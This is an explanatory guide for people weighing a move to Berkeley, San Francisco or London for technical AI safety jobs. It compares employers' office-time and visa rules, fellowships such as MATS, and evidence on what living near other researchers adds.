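# Whether to move to Berkeley, San Francisco or London for technical AI safety work

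## Where technical AI safety work is done

Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is experimental. Researchers try to work out what happens inside a model (interpretability), test what it can do and tends to do (evaluations), attack its safeguards to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and design ways to get useful work out of a model that might be trying to cause harm (AI control). Others study the mathematics of how advanced AI systems reason, or protect the hardware and software that AI runs on.

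The people who do this work are concentrated in a few cities. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a forum essay in favour of spreading the field out, puts most of them in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with smaller groups in Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. The essay gives no headcounts, but the main employers' locations are consistent with its list. The main hubs for technical work are the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Berkeley, and London. Both have many employers, shared offices and researchers.

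### Who employs people

The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each runs safety teams inside a much larger business. Nonprofits are far smaller. Redwood Research, one of the better-known ones, had 12 full-time employees when Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. The British government has its own research body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *Peter Wallich*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's profile of a former adviser there.

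University groups are more scattered. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, says its alumni have joined academic groups including ones at UC Berkeley, New York University, Northeastern University and the Montreal institute Mila. Some researchers have no employer and live on grants, so they can in principle work from anywhere. One MATS alumnus went home to Australia and found funding for a project with a collaborator from the programme.

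### Berkeley

Berkeley, a university city about 45 minutes from San Francisco, has many of the field's nonprofits and shared offices. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small group there that tries to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. ARC hosts fellows at its Berkeley offices, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme page.

The concentration built up over years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI risk nonprofit, was based in Berkeley well before the current boom. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre at UC Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives establishing AI safety as an academic field as one reason for the grant.

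Redwood Research began work in mid-2021 with six or seven staff and had about ten by that October, when *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Buck, 2021) introduced it to forum readers. Around the same time, Redwood opened Constellation, which an early Redwood hiring post describes as "a shared office space we created" so that organisations concerned with humanity's long-run future could trade knowledge. People from ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy often worked there, so researchers shared an office with staff of a major funder. By spring 2022, Redwood was advertising for more operations staff to expand the office, which was next to a train station in downtown Berkeley.

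In June 2023 Constellation was still a Redwood project, but people from roughly 20 organisations used it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*, the record of a $3 million grant. By the time a further $3.2 million followed, Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support* described it as an independent research centre. Nate Thomas, Redwood's co-founder and first chief executive, went on to run Constellation, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* page; Nicole Ross is now its interim head. Constellation now fills seven floors and houses more than 25 organisations. Its staff also support fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI.

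Constellation chooses the people and teams it hosts, so a newcomer cannot simply rent a desk there. Berkeley has at least one other office for AI safety work, FAR Labs, which the nonprofit FAR.AI runs. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space* reproduces the record of a $280,000 grant towards the office.

Constellation tells prospective founders that "AI safety has its cluster in Berkeley." It is recruiting them to work in its own building, which is a reason to give the claim somewhat less weight. The claim is plausible for nonprofits, but jobs at frontier labs are concentrated in San Francisco.

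### San Francisco

Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Anthropic's is in the SoMa district (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). OpenAI advertises its *Data Scientist, Safety* role in both San Francisco and New York.

Some nonprofits also work in San Francisco. The Center for AI Safety, which combines technical research with advocacy, was advertising on-site research engineering jobs there in May 2026, according to ZipRecruiter's *Center for AI Safety Jobs* (2026). The city also has a shared office, Mox. Trains connect San Francisco and Berkeley, so someone who lives in either can look for work in both, though a daily commute of 45 minutes each way is a real drawback.

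### London

Google DeepMind, a frontier lab, has its headquarters in London. The city also has several nonprofits and a government institute, UK AISI, which does technical research as well as advising ministers. Joseph Bloom, a former MATS fellow, leads a team at the institute that works on interpretability and on whether humans can monitor what AI systems are doing. Apollo Research, a nonprofit-style research organisation whose founders met through MATS, also employs people in London. London AI Safety Research Labs (LASR Labs) runs a training programme in the city, and *Jobs* (2026), a directory of vacancies, lists its summer 2026 round as an entry-level opening.

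Anthropic and OpenAI have branches in London, but they may not do the same work as the headquarters, so it helps applicants to check where a particular team is based. For example, the London version of OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* listing is for a job in the Trust & Safety group. The job covers both misuse and misalignment, but the listing is not evidence that OpenAI's alignment researchers work in London.

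The main shared office is LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI. Space for the field seems to be growing quickly. La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (6 December 2026) reported a letting of 82,000 square feet, about 7,600 square metres. Oxford and Cambridge also have safety researchers, and each is about an hour away by train.

### How openings divide between the cities

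In 2023 a user of the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, counted its AI safety and policy roles by city. Of 112 roles, 61 (54%) were in San Francisco, 16 (14%) were in London, and 35 (31%) were elsewhere or remote. "San Francisco" presumably included Berkeley. The count doesn't separate technical jobs from policy ones. The British government set up its AI institute only late that year, so the London figure probably misses most of the institute's hiring.

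Those numbers are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published a matching count for 2026. The closest substitute is *AI Engineering* (2026), a tally of job-board data from 27 April that covers AI engineering in general. Of the 4,931 jobs that could be assigned to a place, 48% were in the Bay Area. Remote jobs made up about 12% and all of Europe about 11%. Safety jobs may be distributed differently, since government and nonprofit employers matter more in this field, but nothing in the tally suggests the Bay Area has lost its lead. Readers can get a current figure in a few minutes by using the city filter on the 80,000 Hours job board.

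Seniority may matter more than geography for someone starting out. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 openings at eight safety organisations as of 17 June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small, and plenty of hiring happens without a public listing. Even so, a newcomer who moves to a hub without an offer will probably find few entry-level vacancies there.

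### The MATS fellowship

Fellowships fill part of that gap, and MATS has become a common way into the field. A nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London runs it, and 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, the first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors. It spent five weeks online, then eight weeks in Berkeley. The *Summer 2026* cohort had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

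Applicants choose broad research tracks and then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Successful applicants work full time for 10 to 12 weeks on a research project. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, get help from a research manager, usually submit a research plan midway, and present their results at the end. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, plus travel, housing and weekday meals.

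Most MATS fellows in both 2026 cohorts worked from Berkeley. The summer cohort ran from June to August. Some fellows with British mentors were to work in London, which was also the fallback for people who could not get a US visa, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, an advertisement for the programme. The autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December and was the first under MATS's new schedule of three cohorts a year. The next cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, again in Berkeley and London, but MATS closed applications for it in September. MATS allows remote participation case by case, depending mainly on the mentor.

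After the main programme, MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, during which they do funded research and look for jobs. Applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS accepts about 80% of applicants and has said that about 75% of all fellows continue. It pays extension fellows a monthly stipend and covers their housing and computing costs. They can work from Berkeley, London or Washington, or remotely if their mentor agrees.

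The main programme requires about three months away from home, with housing paid. Fellows don't have to decide where to live longer term until the extension. By then, they have some experience of a hub and perhaps a better idea of which employers are interested in them.

### Four ways to take part

Moving means living within commuting distance of an office in a hub. It opens the widest range of jobs to anyone with the legal right to work in the hub's country. It also costs the most and is the hardest to undo.

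A travel-in arrangement means keeping a home elsewhere and coming to the office for regular blocks, such as one week a month. The employer has to agree to it. Distance also matters, since taking a train to London every month is much easier than flying to San Francisco.

MATS offers a short, fixed-term stay, and Constellation offers several for people at different career stages. Constellation's Astra Fellowship pairs emerging researchers with senior advisers, while its Visiting Fellowship gives full-time AI safety researchers three to six months of funding and a place to work in Berkeley. Its six-month residency for founders requires an average of at least three days a week in the building. Constellation also hosts much shorter visits, and invites experienced professionals from other industries who are considering the field (*General Hosting & Visitors*). A short stay can be a trial before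 a move, or a way to meet people before going home to work remotely.

Working remotely means either taking a role with no regular office attendance or living on a grant as an independent researcher. Remote roles are often open only to people in certain countries. Some remote workers can still work alongside others, because Boston, Toronto, New York and Singapore all have shared offices that welcome AI safety work. Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin and Denver do not yet have a dedicated hub, according to *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, despite their large pools of technical talent.

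## Checking what the job requires

Whether someone can travel in or work remotely depends largely on the employer. Some employers want staff in the office most of the week, while others hire in most countries. Rules may also differ between teams at the same company. The terms are worth checking before choosing a city, because a few minutes of checking can rule one out.

### Reading the location terms

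A job posting usually gives location terms in several places, and they don't always match. The heading names a place, sometimes with a label such as "hybrid". A standard paragraph near the end gives the company-wide minimum for office time. A separate note may raise or lower that minimum for the specific job, in which case applicants should go by the note.

Location labels are the least reliable part of a job listing. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform* is labelled "Remote-Friendly (Travel-Required)", but it still requires Anthropic's usual minimum of a quarter of the time in an office. A job board tagged *Research Lead* (2026), an opening at FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the FAR Labs office in Berkeley, as "On-site", although FAR.AI's own terms further down the listing allow remote work. Someone searching for remote jobs by label alone would miss this one, even though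 it doesn't require travel.

Applicants outside the US and UK have two more things to check. A remote role may not be open in their country, since the employer needs a legal way to pay people there. The employer may also sponsor work visas only for some roles or only for in-person staff. If a posting leaves either point out, it makes sense to ask early, because applying can take a lot of time. FAR.AI estimates that candidates for the Research Lead job spend about 50 hours on the process, mostly on a paid trial.

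### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), dated 30 June, advertises a job in San Francisco. Anthropic prefers candidates who live in the Bay Area. It expects all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time, and some roles require more. It sponsors visas, but can't do so successfully for every role or candidate.

A year has about 260 weekdays, so the 25% minimum comes to 65 days. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, most staff are in the Bay Area, but some live further away and come in for one week a month. That makes 60 days a year, five too few. A thirteenth week would close the gap, and so would excluding leave and public holidays. Someone with 33 days of these works about 227 days a year, and a quarter of that is 57. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts, but it describes the one-week pattern itself,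 so the five days probably don't matter. Someone who lives two hours from the office could meet the same minimum by coming in a little more than one day a week.

It is less clear who pays for the travel. Anthropic lists relocation support and commuter benefits, but doesn't mention flights or hotels for staff who come in monthly. The alignment posting doesn't mention them either. Unless a recruiter confirms otherwise, applicants should budget as if they will pay for all twelve trips themselves. Anyone considering this arrangement could ask:

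- Does this team accept one week a month, and do colleagues who live elsewhere come in during the same week?
- Does the company pay for any of the travel or accommodation?
- Which countries or US states can the employee live in?
- Would the arrangement continue after a change of manager or team?

Old accounts of Anthropic's flexibility may be out of date. A March 2025 copy of its posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* described the job as "Remote-Friendly" and listed San Francisco, Seattle and New York as locations. The June 2026 version lists only San Francisco. This is only one team's posting, and the 25% minimum still leaves room for people who live elsewhere, but the team now seems keener on local candidates.

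Anthropic is hiring for its London alignment team in only two research areas: AI control, and building deliberately misaligned models to study how failures arise. Candidates must be based in London at least 25% of the time and travel occasionally to San Francisco, where the team has its hub. Anthropic also warns that London applicants may not hear back unless they are an unusually strong fit, because it is giving priority to its San Francisco teams. Someone who could legally work in either country would probably have better odds applying in San Francisco.

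For a few jobs, the 25% figure is far too low. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* requires five days a week in the office, even though the posting also includes the standard 25% paragraph. The job is to keep the training of Anthropic's main models running, so it isn't a safety role in the usual sense.

Nobody needs to move just to apply. Anthropic holds all its interviews by video call and can work around time zones. It can also be flexible about attendance while a new employee is relocating.

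### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI asks for more office time. Its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job is in San Francisco, with three days a week in the office and help with relocation. The same terms apply to its *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* job, which studies whether people can catch misbehaviour by monitoring a model's written reasoning. Neither job could be done by coming in for one week a month.

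OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* posting has the same three-day rule, but the team is also open to "exceptional remote candidates" who can work independently and collaborate closely with colleagues. The other two postings have no such line, so the exception seems to be specific to the team rather than company policy. The wording suggests that a newcomer without a research record would find it hard to qualify. None of the three postings mentions visa sponsorship, and the Alignment Science posting doesn't specify which countries a remote employee could live in.

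Google DeepMind's safety team is more relaxed, at least informally. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team is flexible on location, though they expect most people to be most productive in San Francisco or London. Shah's view matters because he leads the team, but the formal listings are less helpful. The London version of *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (Google DeepMind, 2026) doesn't give a minimum office time or any visa terms. The US version lets applicants choose a preferred location from San Francisco, Mountain View and New York.

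Under Google's general policy for US staff, most employees spend about three days a week in the office, and some roles need more, according to the company-verified text in Glassdoor's *Work From Home*. Employees can apply to work fully remotely, depending on their role and their team's needs. A remote job on the safety team therefore looks possible but not guaranteed, and candidates who need one should raise it with the team before the interviews. The policy may not apply in London.

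### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is unusual in offering staff a choice of government offices. They can work from central London, Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Work is hybrid, with some flexibility for occasional remote work abroad. A researcher in Edinburgh could take a job at AISI without moving, though most of their colleagues might be in London.

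The institute doesn't publish a single figure for office time. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes hybrid working as discretionary in its *Research Scientist* listing. The institute's *Cyber Security researcher* job description required people to be able to work from the Whitehall office for "parts of the week", with flexibility to work remotely otherwise. It's best to ask the hiring manager how many days that means.

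AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and can sponsor visas. Security vetting may be the bigger obstacle for people arriving from abroad. The lower levels usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the stricter Developed Vetting usually requires at least ten. Not every role needs vetting, so it is worth checking each advertisement. AISI had no technical vacancies in late November 2026, which is a good reason not to move to London just for a job there.

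### METR and Redwood Research

METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests whether frontier models could pose serious threats. In a March advertisement for technical staff, METR (2026) said its technical team works from the office three to five days a week and asked applicants to mention if that would be a constraint. In its general-interest form, which dates from 2023, METR fairly strongly prefers people who can come in for technical roles, but calls remote work "not a complete dealbreaker". Operations staff have to relocate.

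By August, METR had relaxed the wording for at least one job, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. The listing is headed "Hybrid Preferred", and METR is "happy to be flexible" about attendance. This may be because the job involves working inside frontier labs for up to several weeks at a time. Someone who took it while living outside Berkeley would still travel a lot.

METR gives new staff a stipend for moving to the Bay Area and can probably sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B, a US skilled-worker visa outside the annual lottery. Its hiring process may include an in-person trial of about two days, which would let applicants see the office before deciding whether to move. METR promises on its *Careers* page to reimburse travel and lodging for the trial.

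Redwood Research has hired for Berkeley since its early days, but its documents give only limited evidence of how strictly it requires people to work there now. The clearest statement is in an undated, now closed form for people interested in working at Redwood, written while it still ran Constellation: "We expect staff to work on-site." The form added that Redwood would consider people who needed visas. Redwood's more recent *Member of Technical Staff* describes the job as based in Berkeley and doesn't mention remote work. In November 2026, Redwood was still advertising for technical and operations staff, but its main careers page gave no location terms.

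This record shows that Redwood has consistently preferred Berkeley, but it might still accept a strong candidate who wanted to travel in, and the old on-site rule may no longer apply in full. Emailing Redwood is a better way to find out than guessing from an old form.

Redwood and UK AISI don't give a number of days. For employers that do, the terms look like this over a year of 260 weekdays:

| Employer and job | Time in the office | Days a year |
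|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard minimum | 25% | 65 |
| OpenAI, San Francisco safety roles | 3 days a week | 156 |
| Google, most US staff | about 3 days a week | about 156 |
| METR, technical staff | 3 to 5 days a week | 156 to 260 |
| Anthropic, London pretraining role | 5 days a week | 260 |

The gap between 65 and 156 days matters most for anyone hoping to keep a home elsewhere, because monthly visits are enough to cover 65 days, while 156 days requires living within reach of the office every week.

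### Employers that hire remotely

FAR.AI is the clearest example of a technical safety employer that doesn't require a move. Its *Research Scientist* role can be done remotely, or in person in Berkeley or Singapore. FAR.AI sponsors visas for in-person employees and can hire remotely in most countries. People outside the US and Singapore work as contractors or through an employer of record, a company that formally employs someone on another organisation's behalf. Candidates should ask which arrangement they would have, because contractors often have to arrange their own taxes, insurance and pension.

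FAR.AI lets even a *Research Lead*, who builds and manages a team, work remotely. It also pays for work-related travel in that role, but doesn't specify in its terms whether this includes regular trips to Berkeley.

Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks develop during training, is remote-first but pays a bonus to staff who live near one of its offices.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

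The Anthropic Fellows Program has looser attendance rules than a staff job at Anthropic, but stricter immigration rules. Fellows work full time for four months on a safety research project with a mentor from the company. Anthropic provides shared workspaces in Berkeley and London and also accepts remote fellows in the US, UK or Canada. It asks applicants whether they could work from Berkeley or London full time or part time.

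Fellows must have or obtain full-time work authorisation in one of those three countries and live in that country during the programme. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them. A Canadian citizen could take part from Toronto, but someone in India with no right to work in any of the three countries could not take part, even remotely.

The posting is easy to misread because Anthropic's standard staff terms, including the 25% minimum and the offer of visa sponsorship, appear at the bottom, though Anthropic notes just above them that they don't apply to fellows. The remote and visa rules were the same in Anthropic's May 2026 copy of the posting. The next cohort should start in January 2027, according to the University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026).

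A remote fellowship may only postpone the question of moving. More than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from Anthropic, and the staff location rules would apply to anyone who accepted one.

### Why employers want people together

Employers rarely explain their attendance rules at length, and their reasons depend on the work. Anthropic gives the most concrete reason, for its pretraining team. It tells applicants that during a model launch, the team's engineers work "in tight lockstep" on problems that can't wait until the next day. Most safety research has nothing as urgent as a training run failing at the weekend, so this reason doesn't apply well to it.

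Google wants people in the office so that they can collaborate. According to Glassdoor, teams at Google choose which days to come in together. Office time is less useful when colleagues are at home, so someone travelling in should try to match their team's schedule. Redwood Research hoped Constellation would lead to knowledge-sharing, which is a broader benefit because it doesn't depend on people having the same employer.

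Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea that everybody could go fully remote forever "one of the tech industry's worst mistakes", in a remark reprinted in *QOTD by Sam Altman on remote working* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). His view helps explain OpenAI's three-day rule, but it is one executive's opinion about a whole industry, and OpenAI's alignment team is willing to make exceptions.

Working together in person probably helps small teams with ill-defined problems most, and a lot of safety research is done by such teams. They may change their research question several times in one project, which is easier to sort out in person. None of these employers' postings includes an estimate of how much a remote team would lose.

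The employers that hire remotely are evidence against the strongest versions of these arguments. According to its *Research Lead* posting, FAR.AI has grown to more than 40 staff and published more than 40 papers since July 2022, while allowing people to work from most countries. That is good evidence that a technical safety organisation can function with remote staff, but it doesn't show whether the same people would have done more in one building. Employers that insist on attendance also lose good candidates who can't or won't move.

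Newcomers may find it harder to get jobs with flexible locations. OpenAI wants remote candidates who need little supervision. FAR.AI's Research Lead role is not for people new to the field, and FAR.AI asks Research Scientist applicants for a PhD or several years of research experience. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepts people regardless of previous experience and gives them a mentor. A remote fellowship may therefore be more realistic than a remote job for a newcomer who can't move.

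## Judging what being nearby would add

A newcomer whose job lets them choose where to live has to estimate what they would gain by living near other safety researchers. The likely gains are unpublished information, collaborators, feedback, references and motivation. Only some of these depend on the city, since a fellowship or a good mentor can provide others, sometimes remotely.

Most of the direct evidence comes from MATS participants. It suggests that newcomers gain a lot from a few months among other researchers, but it is much less informative about whether they should then settle in a hub.

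### One fellow's account from 2026

A fellow from Cape Town spent January to March 2026 at MATS in Berkeley. He could count the AI safety researchers in his home country on his fingers. In Berkeley, he avoided pursuing two good ideas because he learned, while chatting to other fellows over dinner, that other people were already working on them. He couldn't have found this online, though it wasn't secret.

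The timing probably made these conversations more valuable. His team spent about five of its 12 weeks looking for a project, and dropping an idea at that stage wastes much less work than dropping it after months of experiments.

He got less out of events outside MATS. He enjoyed them, but none led to anything significant, and he thought the time was usually better spent on his project. He advises fellows to use their stay to find friends and potential collaborators instead of looking for someone to hire them. He thinks a mentor's recommendation and a good paper help a job application more than most casual meetings do.

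After the main programme he went home, which gave him some stability while he and his co-author finished a conference paper. He then planned to move to London to continue his extension. He estimates that about 60% of fellows did the extension in London. Americans generally stayed in Berkeley and most others went to London, largely because of visas. He also thinks 10% to 15% of fellows had job offers by the end of the programme or soon after. These are his rough guesses, not MATS figures.

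### Where each gain comes from

Of the five gains, access to unpublished information most plausibly depends on place. The Cape Town fellow got his warnings from other fellows, so they came largely through MATS, but people can also get such information through a shared office. One alumnus told MATS that the programme had led to membership of LISA, the London office, and from there to friends in several organisations who pass on information. Some of this also happens online, in a busy MATS Slack workspace where fellows can message a paper's authors directly and see job openings. Alumni can use it from anywhere, but moving to Berkeley without joining a programme doesn't automatically give someone access.

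*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, draws on surveys from the start and end of the programme. The median fellow gained five professional connections, meaning people in the field they would feel comfortable asking for advice or support, and five potential collaborators. Both counts include other fellows. Remote fellows reported smaller gains, which Rocket and colleagues take as a sign that networking events helped, but this is weak evidence because only five of the 63 fellows were fully remote.

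The same fellows rated connections outside the cohort as a small part of the programme's value. Mentorship was the most valuable part for 38% of them, and half of the others chose their peers. A newcomer who moved to Berkeley on their own would have neither a mentor nor a cohort at first.

In a later survey, in 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what had lasted, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, but 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey covered. Almost half said they would still benefit from more connections to collaborators.

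Feedback depends mainly on the mentor. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Some mentors did this by video. One fellow said that talking ideas through with a remote mentor was "a huge value add", but another's remote mentor offered one meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week in the final weeks and little help in between. In the 2024 alumni survey, the less useful mentors were generally those with little time or little mentoring experience. So it makes sense to ask how many hours a mentor can offer before asking which city they live in.

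References also come from people who know someone's work, wherever they live. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents, lists what alumni thought MATS had done for them:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
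| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

The analysis describes connections and credentials as the dominant answers, but skill was the most common single answer. Fellows can take skills, a CV and a reference home with them. A reference from inside the field seems especially useful for getting into MATS itself. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references did. A newcomer could earn such a reference through a remote project.

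Motivation is the hardest gain to attribute to being nearby. The Cape Town fellow usually worked from about nine in the morning until close to midnight, with breaks, although others later told him these hours were longer than average. He thought the pace was surprisingly sustainable because MATS took care of meals, housing and most chores. Someone who moves independently gets the ambitious colleagues but still has to shop and cook. One reader of his account doubted that people can work that intensely for years, while another thought only those who don't enjoy the work would burn out.

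Company seems to help people who work alone. One alumnus told MATS that independent research is "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and that connections from the programme had made a real difference. A shared office in Boston or Toronto might also help with loneliness, though it would offer fewer contacts in the field.

### Staying on after the programme

The MATS extension is a useful test because fellows have more choice about where to work. The best-documented extension ran from April to July 2024 with 36 fellows, of whom 45% worked from LISA in London, 11% from FAR Labs in Berkeley and 45% remotely. The remote fellows mainly gave visa and personal reasons, though some lived in the US and preferred to work somewhere other than Berkeley.

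MATS got 16 responses to a survey at the end of that extension and 18 to a follow-up about five months after the programme. About three quarters of fellows had published their research in some form. Some said they felt more isolated than in the main programme, or missed its collaborative energy. Most of the people who answered the first survey had been at LISA, so remote work may not explain this. The extension also had fewer organised activities and less contact with mentors, which could make people feel isolated in any city.

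Having a desk in a hub didn't guarantee that people used it. Of the fellows who signed up for LISA, 58% came in regularly, 25% less often and 17% rarely or never.

Alumni of that extension advised future fellows who want to work remotely to choose their location and working conditions carefully, and to "consider at least visiting London or Berkeley". This is much weaker than telling people to settle there. They also advised fellows to find collaborators early and to approach people at the hub even when it feels awkward.

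The remote share has probably fallen since then. By mid-2026, MATS said that extension fellows worked mainly from its London and Berkeley offices, which fits the Cape Town fellow's estimate. This may be because fellows now see more value in the hubs, or because MATS's housing support makes it easier to stay in one.

People who have lived in hubs disagree about the longer term. matthes (2026), in *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, argues that most people overestimate the benefits of living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months. The essay addresses effective altruists (EAs), who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of matthes's friends in hubs work from home most days and attend at most two community events a month. One reader replied that this is still 10 to 20 events a year, which is a lot.

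matthes makes exceptions for people early in their careers and for those whose team already works in one place. Both exceptions cover many newcomers to AI safety, so the essay is a better argument for leaving a hub later than for never going. The author also lives in Sheffield, about two hours from London by train, and can still visit easily.

The clearest case for staying in a hub came from another reader of the essay, who had moved home to Melbourne after more than four years in Oxford and London. They suspected that the move had greatly reduced their impact, even though they still went to one or two conferences a year. They missed the deeper connections and the chance conversations at work. They also thought that living outside a hub does less harm if someone stays in the same country and time zone as the main employers. Someone looking for work in London would therefore probably lose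 less by living in Sheffield than in Melbourne.

### Why the surveys can't isolate the effect of place

Comparing MATS fellows with people who stayed at home is an unreliable way to judge what being in Berkeley adds.

MATS chooses its fellows for their ability. In summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants, or about 5%. Many of those chosen would probably have done well anywhere. Alumni surveys are also voluntary, and people with good news may be more likely to reply. *MATS fellow selection* warns that the 2025 survey is biased towards engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating its results as an upper bound.

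Besides a new location, MATS gives fellows a mentor, a research manager, housing, meals and computing power. The Cape Town fellow had assumed that he could have paid for his experiments' computing out of his previous salary, but concluded that he probably couldn't have. MATS budgeted about $1,000 a week in computing for each fellow in his cohort, and he and his teammate asked for $3,000 more. MATS now arranges $8,000 a month in computing for extension fellows. A researcher who moves to Berkeley without this support might make less progress than one who stays at home with the same computing budget as a fellow.

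Visas also make comparisons between cities unreliable. If Americans mostly stay in Berkeley and others mostly go to London, differences in their later careers could come from nationality as much as from location. Remote fellows may differ in other ways, because MATS is more open to remote participation from people with family or other obligations.

A fairer test of location would give similar fellows the same mentor, budget and support in different places, which these surveys weren't designed to do. The surveys are reasonable evidence that MATS helps people, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer could get the same benefits just by living nearby.

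Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thinks the programme should be compared with getting funding as a junior researcher, moving to a hub and hoping to find a mentor there. He argues that many applicants MATS turns down are already very capable and still can't find a better option. He has an interest in the programme looking good, but his point is consistent with what fellows report, since mentors and peers are what a new arrival would lack.

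### Studies of distance and remote work

Research on other kinds of work avoids some of these problems, though it raises the question of how well the results carry over.

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over two or more, using 4 million patents and 20 million research papers published between 1960 and 2020. Their main measure was disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without also citing the older papers it built on, which suggests that it replaced them.

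In the raw data, 28% of papers by teams in one place were disruptive, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues accounted for factors including field, period, team size and differences between individual authors. The adjusted shares were 20.4% and 19.5%, a difference of about nine disruptive papers per thousand. For a single researcher, a better mentor or a better project would easily outweigh an effect that small. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average in their first five years.

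The results on how teams divide the work are more relevant to newcomers. Lin and colleagues used contribution statements from about 90,000 papers to see which authors had helped to conceive the research. When the same scientists switched from local to remote teams, their chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%. In remote teams, two authors with equal citations had a 33% chance of developing ideas together, compared with 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Local teams showed no such decline, although this may partly reflect students working with their supervisors.

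This is a real reason for a junior researcher to work near a senior one, and it fits AI safety fairly well because choosing the right question is a large part of the job. But the data end in 2020 and cover all of science, including fields that need laboratories. Safety researchers mostly share code and documents, which are easier to work on remotely. A mentor who involves a remote fellow in choosing the project may also avoid much of the problem.

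The study measured how far teammates were from each other, not from a hub. By its definition, a team split between Berkeley and London is remote. Someone whose collaborators are all in London would therefore gain little on this measure by moving to Berkeley, and might lose a convenient time zone.

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports the best experiment on office time. The study followed 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a large Chinese travel company, for six months. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in all week. Because birthdays decided who got the option, the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

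The hybrid group was a third less likely to quit (4.8% left, compared with 7.2% of the others). Bloom and colleagues found no significant difference in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or in how much code engineers wrote. Innovation scores, where the company recorded them, didn't differ either.

This is good evidence that someone with a hybrid role, such as OpenAI's three-day jobs, needn't go in every day to do well. It is much weaker evidence about fully remote work or coming in for one week a month, because everyone in the trial was in the office at least three days a week. The employees had also been at the company for more than six years on average, so most already knew their colleagues. A newcomer might lose more by staying at home. Bloom and colleagues note that earlier studies of fully remote work often found lower productivity, though mostly in jobs such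 as call-centre work, and that being fully remote can hold back promotions.

### What a short visit can and can't tell you

A visit may provide some of these benefits without a move. In a 2022 essay, a community organiser urged effective altruists to spend a summer in the Bay Area. The organiser argued that visitors could meet researchers who are often fully booked at conferences, hear about fellowships and grants early, and learn where research groups disagree. The organiser had been planning a career in alignment without realising how different the groups' basic assumptions were, and could easily have spent a long time on an approach they would later reject. The organiser guessed that talking to well-connected people elsewhere would provide less than half of the benefit.

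A year later, the author added a correction saying that they still thought the Bay Area was great, but that the essay was overconfident. Much of what they gained had depended on their personality, what they did each day and the office they could use. Visitors without a good office or an easy way to meet people often gained much less. The author also acknowledged that as many people may dislike the area as like it, and that the essay hadn't considered London, Oxford or Cambridge as alternatives.

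One critic of the essay also argued that getting to know the right people takes time away from learning the mathematics or engineering that the work requires. This matters more for a technical researcher than for a community organiser, whose job is largely to know people.

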